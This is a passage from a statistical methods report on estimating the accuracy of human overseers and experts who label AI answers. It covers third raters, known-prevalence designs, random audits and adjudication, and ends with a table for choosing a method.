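| Good | Moderate | 31,002 | 2,120 | 4,777 | 30,000 |

Under the other two criteria, the required sample size with two tests was "infinite" in every case, meaning that it exceeded the search limit of 100,000 subjects. This happened because two tests in one population do not identify the model.

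The third test helps less if it makes the same errors as the second. In an oversight experiment, this would correspond to two experts who had learned the same mistake. Dendukuri and colleagues tried correlations of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 between those two tests. In the case that had needed 2,120 subjects, the required sample size rose to close to 10,000 under the average-length criterion and approached infinity under the other two. The calculations did not cover errors shared between the new test and the others, which would correspond to an overseer who repeats an expert's mistakes.

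The quality of the third test also matters. In calculations for estimating a low prevalence, adding a good test to two moderate ones cut the required sample from 3,368 to 222, while adding a moderate test to two good ones barely changed it, from 132 to 133. If a team already has a good expert, a third label from someone clearly worse is therefore unlikely to help much.

In some studies, even three tests were too few. Dendukuri and colleagues calculated that a three-test study of a new method for tracing tuberculosis transmission would need 17,300 cases under the average-length criterion and 51,000 under average coverage. They recommended first running studies to better measure the accuracy of the two existing tests. An oversight team would similarly test its experts before labelling more items.

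McGill University's *Bayesian sample size determination for prevalence and diagnostic studies* (2019) is the manual for a free-standing Windows program that does such calculations.

### Known prevalence instead of a third label

Dendukuri and colleagues then repeated the 2,120-subject calculation for a group whose prevalence was known to be around 70%, using a Beta(70, 30) prior. The required sample was 416 subjects with three tests and 440 with two. Correlation between the second and third tests now raised the three-test figure only slightly, to between 427 and 435. They advise anyone measuring a test's accuracy to choose a group whose prevalence is well known.

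Part of this improvement comes from the high prevalence, which provides more infected people on whom to measure sensitivity. The comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of knowing the prevalence. The second test also kept its informative prior, so the missing information did not all come from knowing the prevalence.

If the researcher in the worked example knows that exactly 60% of the answers are correct, one stratum has four unknowns instead of five, with three independent counts to estimate them from. The expert also accepts 60% of the answers, so the expert must reject as many correct answers as they accept wrong ones. An expert with a sensitivity of 0.90 must then have a specificity of 0.85, and one with a sensitivity of 0.94 must have a specificity of 0.91. One more fact about the expert would determine everything else. Verdicts on the wrong answers among the 100 known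 ones now also help to estimate the sensitivity, which reduces its standard error from 0.04 to about 0.03.

It is sometimes possible to know how many answers are correct without knowing which ones are. For yes-or-no questions with exactly one right answer, an AI can write one argument for "yes" and another for "no", so exactly half of the arguments reach the correct conclusion. Different people should judge the two arguments, since anyone who sees both knows that one must be wrong.

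Multiple-choice questions can provide two strata with known prevalences. If a question has four options and one is right, a claim that a randomly chosen option is right will be correct 25% of the time, and a claim that it is wrong will be correct 75% of the time. The overseer in the worked example would accept 47.5% of the first kind of claim and 72.5% of the second. The acceptance rate rises by 25 percentage points while the prevalence rises by 50, so the overseer's Youden index is 0.50. Extrapolating linearly to a prevalence of zero gives an acceptance rate of 35%, so the specificity is 65%.

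This calculation uses no expert labels and doesn't assume that anyone's errors are independent. With 400 claims of each kind, all from different questions, the standard error of the specificity is about 0.04, lower than the standard error the original two-stratum design achieved with 800 expert labels.

The overseer has to be equally accurate on both kinds of claim, which is doubtful because ruling an option out is a different task from confirming one. The AI also argues for conclusions the researchers assigned. Its arguments for wrong conclusions may be easier to see through than the mistakes it makes when trying to answer correctly, so the result might not apply to ordinary use. A small set of adjudicated ordinary answers would help check this.

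### Why random audits leave the experts' errors in place

Experts can also audit a random sample of items that an AI judge or an overseer has already scored. Suppose an AI judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. An expert checks a random 1,000 of them, and the expert's acceptance rate is eight percentage points lower than the judge's rate on those 1,000, so the corrected estimate is 62%. Because the sample is random, the judge's average error in it is a fair estimate of its average error on all 10,000, and the correction works however inaccurate the judge is.

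*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method of this type with several AI judges. The method's intervals remained valid when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and when all judges failed together on about 8% of items. Less accurate judges only make the estimate less precise. In simulations where the audit labels were always right, Ameur and colleagues likewise kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points with random audits.

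When experts are fallible, however, the corrected 62% estimates the share of answers an expert would accept, not the share that are correct. In the harder stratum of the worked example, 40% of the answers are correct but the expert accepts 45%, so even auditing every item would give 45%. Auditing the overseer's accuracy over all 800 items would again give 0.71 instead of 0.77.

If researchers have tested the experts on m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers, they can correct the audited share for the experts' errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the precision of the result:

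(standard error)² ≈ [audit variance + π²Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J².

Auditing more items reduces only the audit variance. In the pooled example, with an expert tested on 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, the standard error of the estimated prevalence can't fall below 0.043, however many items the expert audits.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second random sample inside the first. Two people label every audited item, and an adjudicator settles a random share of these items. The method predicts the adjudicator's decision from the two labels and other information, then uses the adjudicated items to correct the predictions. If the adjudicator reviews one in ten items of a given kind, the correction from each reviewed item counts ten times.

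The adjudicator can review more of the items where the two people disagree, but must also review some where they agree. Two experts like the one in the worked example would disagree on 21 of every 100 pooled items. They would both be wrong on 1.5 of those 100 items if their errors were independent, or on 4.5 with the covariance of 0.03.

Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 items, auditing 10% of them and adjudicating 10% to 25% of the audited items. They set the effect of one variable on the true labels to 1, then tried to estimate it. Treating the two coders' majority label as the truth produced badly biased estimates, and the 95% intervals never contained the true effect. The coders tended to make mistakes on the same hard items, and a majority vote can't correct those. When the items to adjudicate were chosen at random, the intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time. Using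 the coders' labels as well as the adjudicated items also gave a smaller typical error than using the adjudicated items alone, except when the coders were so unreliable that their labels added almost nothing.

The bias returned when Chew and Williams made the adjudicator wrong on about 5% of items, and more often on some kinds than others. Adjudication can be unreliable in practice. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), two rounds of human review gave different answers on 39 of 183 items. At least one of two AI judges had disagreed with the benchmark's labels on most of the 183. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which directs experts to the labels that matter most for a final score, also treats their verdicts as true but acknowledges that they may be wrong.

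### Choosing a method

A team can use the table below to decide which additional labels to buy and how to analyze them, given the labels it already has. If several rows apply, the one on shared errors should take priority because those errors can easily go unnoticed.

| Situation | What to buy with about 100 expert judgements | How to estimate the overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One stratum, with known answers available that resemble the items | Expert verdicts on the known answers, plus overseer verdicts if affordable | Bayesian model with the test results as the prior on the expert |
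| One stratum, with no suitable known answers | Adjudication if it costs about two judgements per item, otherwise a third label | Model that includes the adjudicated items, or a three-rater latent class model |
| Two strata with very different prevalences and stable accuracy | Expert verdicts on known answers | Hui–Walter model with the test results as a prior |
| One stratum in which nearly all answers are correct | Expert labels on a new stratum with many wrong answers | Hui–Walter model, if accuracy is stable |
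| Expert and overseer may share errors | Adjudication of random items, including some on which they agree | Direct scoring on the adjudicated items, or a model that estimates the shared errors |
| One group with prevalence fixed by design | Expert verdicts on known answers | Correction using the known prevalence and the expert's test results |
| Two groups with different prevalences fixed by design | Adjudication of some ordinary answers as a check | Change in the overseer's acceptance rate between the groups |
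| The only question is which protocol is better | Expert labels on more items | Ratio of the two protocols' covariances with the expert |
| No money for more labels | Nothing | Range of results over plausible expert accuracies |
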